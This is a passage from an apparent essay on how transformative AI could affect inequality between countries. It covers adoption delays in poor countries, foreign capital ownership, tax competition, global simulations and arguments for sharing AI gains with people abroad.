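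The funder Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) predicts that the gap would widen at first because poor countries would automate later. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour will adopt them later by:

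$$D = 3 \times \log_2 10 \approx 10 \text{ years}$$

The model assumes that a fully automated economy grows by 18% a year, making it about five times as large after ten years. In the central case, a ten-year delay in adoption leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would have been with immediate adoption. The length of the delay is a guess based on earlier technologies. The internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. Poor countries would eventually close the gap if growth in rich countries slowed again, but the gap could be permanent if growth stayed high everywhere.

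Natural resources could help some countries, as oil has helped the Gulf states attract data centres. But resources earn only a small part of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Cheap electricity is also less of an advantage than it seems, because most of the cost of computing is hardware, which has a global price. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing services among 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between them. Slightly more expensive loans or less trusted regulation can cancel out the savings from cheap power.

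### Equal incomes in a poorer country

In the production model that Growiec and colleagues use, foreigners can own a fraction $\zeta_K$ of a country's physical capital and a fraction $\zeta_{AI}$ of its AI software, and they take the income abroad. This can reduce inequality among residents, but it also reduces their total income. If all ten people live in one country and foreigners own part of the capital that would otherwise belong to the resident owner, the result is:

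| Foreign share of capital | Resident owner | Each worker | All residents together | Gini coefficient among residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 955 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 480 | 5 | 525 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 145 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 50 | 0 |

The country in the bottom row is perfectly equal, but its workers are no better off than those in the top row. A government that cared only about the Gini coefficient could reach its goal by letting foreigners take all the capital income. Output is no better a guide to people's interests, since it is 1,000 in every row. Ruan (2026) argues more generally in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that output can rise while people's health, trust in each other or control over their own lives gets worse.

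Foreign ownership reduces inequality among residents only if they have some income that doesn't come from their own capital. If nobody earned a wage and one resident owned all the capital, that resident would still receive all of the residents' income after losing half the capital to foreigners, so the Gini coefficient would not change. Growiec and colleagues keep the foreign share in their formula for inequality under TAI, but it cancels out when capital is the residents' only source of income. Since wages would be a tiny part of income under TAI, inequality might hardly fall until foreigners owned almost all the capital.

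### What a country can tax when the owners live abroad

A government can tax foreign-owned machines on its territory. In the bottom row of the table, a 30% tax on the machines' earnings of 950 would fund a payment of 28.5 to each resident, if the machines stayed in the country.

Trammell and Patel expect capital to move more easily under full automation. Owners can build their next machines in another country instead of shipping existing ones there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and the first raises its tax. At a return of 5% a year, redirecting investment would take around a decade to leave the second country with twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. At a return of 100%, it would take no more than a year. Factories that need no workers could also be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

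Countries would also find it harder to punish tax havens. After 2010, the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that didn't report their American customers. Such threats work because tax havens have small populations and therefore small economies. Under full automation, a haven that attracted enough machines could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

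A country with no AI companies and few machines would have to rely on taxing land, consumption or local sales. Land taxes are limited by what land earns. A consumption tax mostly moves money between residents, so it would achieve nothing in the bottom row of the table, where all residents have the same income. A tax on sales of foreign AI services would also fall on residents if competition keeps prices close to cost, because they would pay it through higher prices. If the seller has market power, part of the tax may come out of its profit, and only that part brings in money from abroad.

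### Simulations of the world economy

Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, estimate the possible effects of these forces in a model of 17 regions covering 99% of the world's population. In their main scenario, automation speeds up tenfold, and capital's share of American income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. This scenario falls well short of TAI, since workers still earn 40% of income.

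By 2050, American output is 71% or 75% higher than without the faster automation (the paper gives both figures), but world output is almost unchanged. Countries with expensive labour adopt the new technology first. China, where labour is cheaper, doesn't adopt the most advanced technology until 2046. The early adopters' demand for investment pushes up interest rates everywhere, so money leaves poorer countries, which then grow more slowly than they would have without AI. Poor countries could therefore lose from AI in absolute terms for decades, a stronger claim than Trammell and Patel's.

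Benzell and Ye also simulate policies for the United States. A basic income of $5,000 a year, paid for by a progressive income tax or a consumption tax, makes the lowest-earning 76% of Americans considerably better off and lowers output by only 2–3% by 2050. If the United States pays for it by raising its corporate tax alone, companies move away and every group ends up worse off. The corporate tax would also have to be extremely high, because profits are a small tax base compared with wages or consumption.

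One version of universal basic capital would offer young people a subsidy of $500 a year to encourage them to save, rather than giving them shares. It would help low earners born between 1980 and 2009, but would lower output by 0.5% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Much of the extra saving would flow abroad, so the United States would gain more if other countries ran similar schemes.

In scenarios where capital's share reaches 90% or more, investors pull so much money out of Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa that their governments can't afford the welfare payments they had planned. Benzell and Ye found these cases hard to simulate and give no full results. In the long run, world output grows so fast that governments have more revenue than they planned to spend, but people who lose welfare payments in the meantime might not live to benefit.

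A newer version of the model suggests the effects on the relative sizes of countries' economies could last all century. *The Global Transition* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) projects that transformative AI would raise the American share of world output in 2100 from 14.4% to 25.3%, and China's from 14.9% to 16.9%. The rest of the world's share would fall from about 71% to 58%.

### Coordinated taxes and shared benefits

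Competition between governments can keep taxes low even if they would all prefer higher ones. Suppose two countries each host machines that earn 950, and each collects 285 from a 30% tax. If one cuts its rate to 20% and attracts all the machines, it collects 380 and the other gets nothing. If both cut to 20%, each keeps its machines but collects only 190. Both countries would do better to agree on 30%. Trammell and Patel consider such an agreement essential if taxes on capital are to limit inequality, and they have a faint hope that AI could help by detecting cheating and making promises easier to enforce. Such agreements have some precedent, since more than 140 countries had committed to a 15% minimum tax on corporate profits by early 2024.

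But a common tax rate wouldn't by itself send any money to countries without machines. Each government would still tax only the capital inside its own borders, so sharing the revenue with poor countries would require a further agreement.

Taxing companies according to where they sell would give more countries a claim on the profits. Growiec and colleagues mention Garman's suggestion that companies contribute to a public capital fund in proportion to their domestic sales. A company could not reduce its contribution by moving a data centre abroad, because its customers would stay where they were. But poor people buy less, so a country with 20% of the world's people might account for only 2% of a company's sales and could then claim only 2% of its profit.

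Under international benefit sharing, a country's share of the gains would no longer depend on machines or sales. A company could name all of humanity as the beneficiary of a windfall clause, or governments could fund a worldwide basic income. Growiec and colleagues say such an income would be needed if machines could do all work. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would be more valuable than it is today but also even more utopian.

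Helping poor countries adopt AI sooner might be easier to agree on. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's annual output. Free software wouldn't be enough, because poor countries would still have to pay for the machines.

### Compatriots and everyone else

The best argument for putting compatriots first is that they share institutions. Citizens obey the same laws and pay for the courts, power grids and research that AI companies rely on, so they can demand that their government justify how it divides the results. They can also vote, so a government that sent most of its dividend abroad might lose the next election, and its successor could abolish the dividend. Rawls applied his difference principle only within a society, and thought that rich peoples owed poor peoples help only until the poor ones could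 run decent institutions of their own.

The best argument for treating everyone equally is that nobody chooses where to be born. People behind a veil of ignorance that hid their nationality would have only about a 4% chance of being American, so they would be unwise to agree to a dividend for Americans alone. Some arguments for sharing within a country also apply across borders. People all over the world wrote the text that companies use to train AI, and an AI catastrophe could kill people in any country. It would be inconsistent to claim that the public co-owns AI for these reasons and then pay only Americans.

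The same amount of money also does more good in poor countries. The $350 billion a year that Sanders's fund is supposed to pay out would give each American more than $1,000, or everyone on Earth just over $40. That $40 would raise the income of someone living on $2.15 a day by about 5%, while $1,000 would raise an American income of $50,000 by 2%. Coefficient Giving counts a 1% rise in income as equally valuable for anyone, and by that standard the $40 does more good for the poorer person than the $1,000 does for the American.

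Special duties to compatriots can justify giving them more, but it is much harder to see how they could justify giving nothing to people abroad who can't meet their basic needs. Expecting each country to look after its own people is reasonable only if every country has something to share, and under TAI many might not. A government could respect its duties both to compatriots and to people abroad by dividing the money. If half of the $350 billion went to the poorest 700 million people, each would receive $250 a year, which would raise the income of someone living on $2.15 a day by almost a third. Each American would still get about $500.
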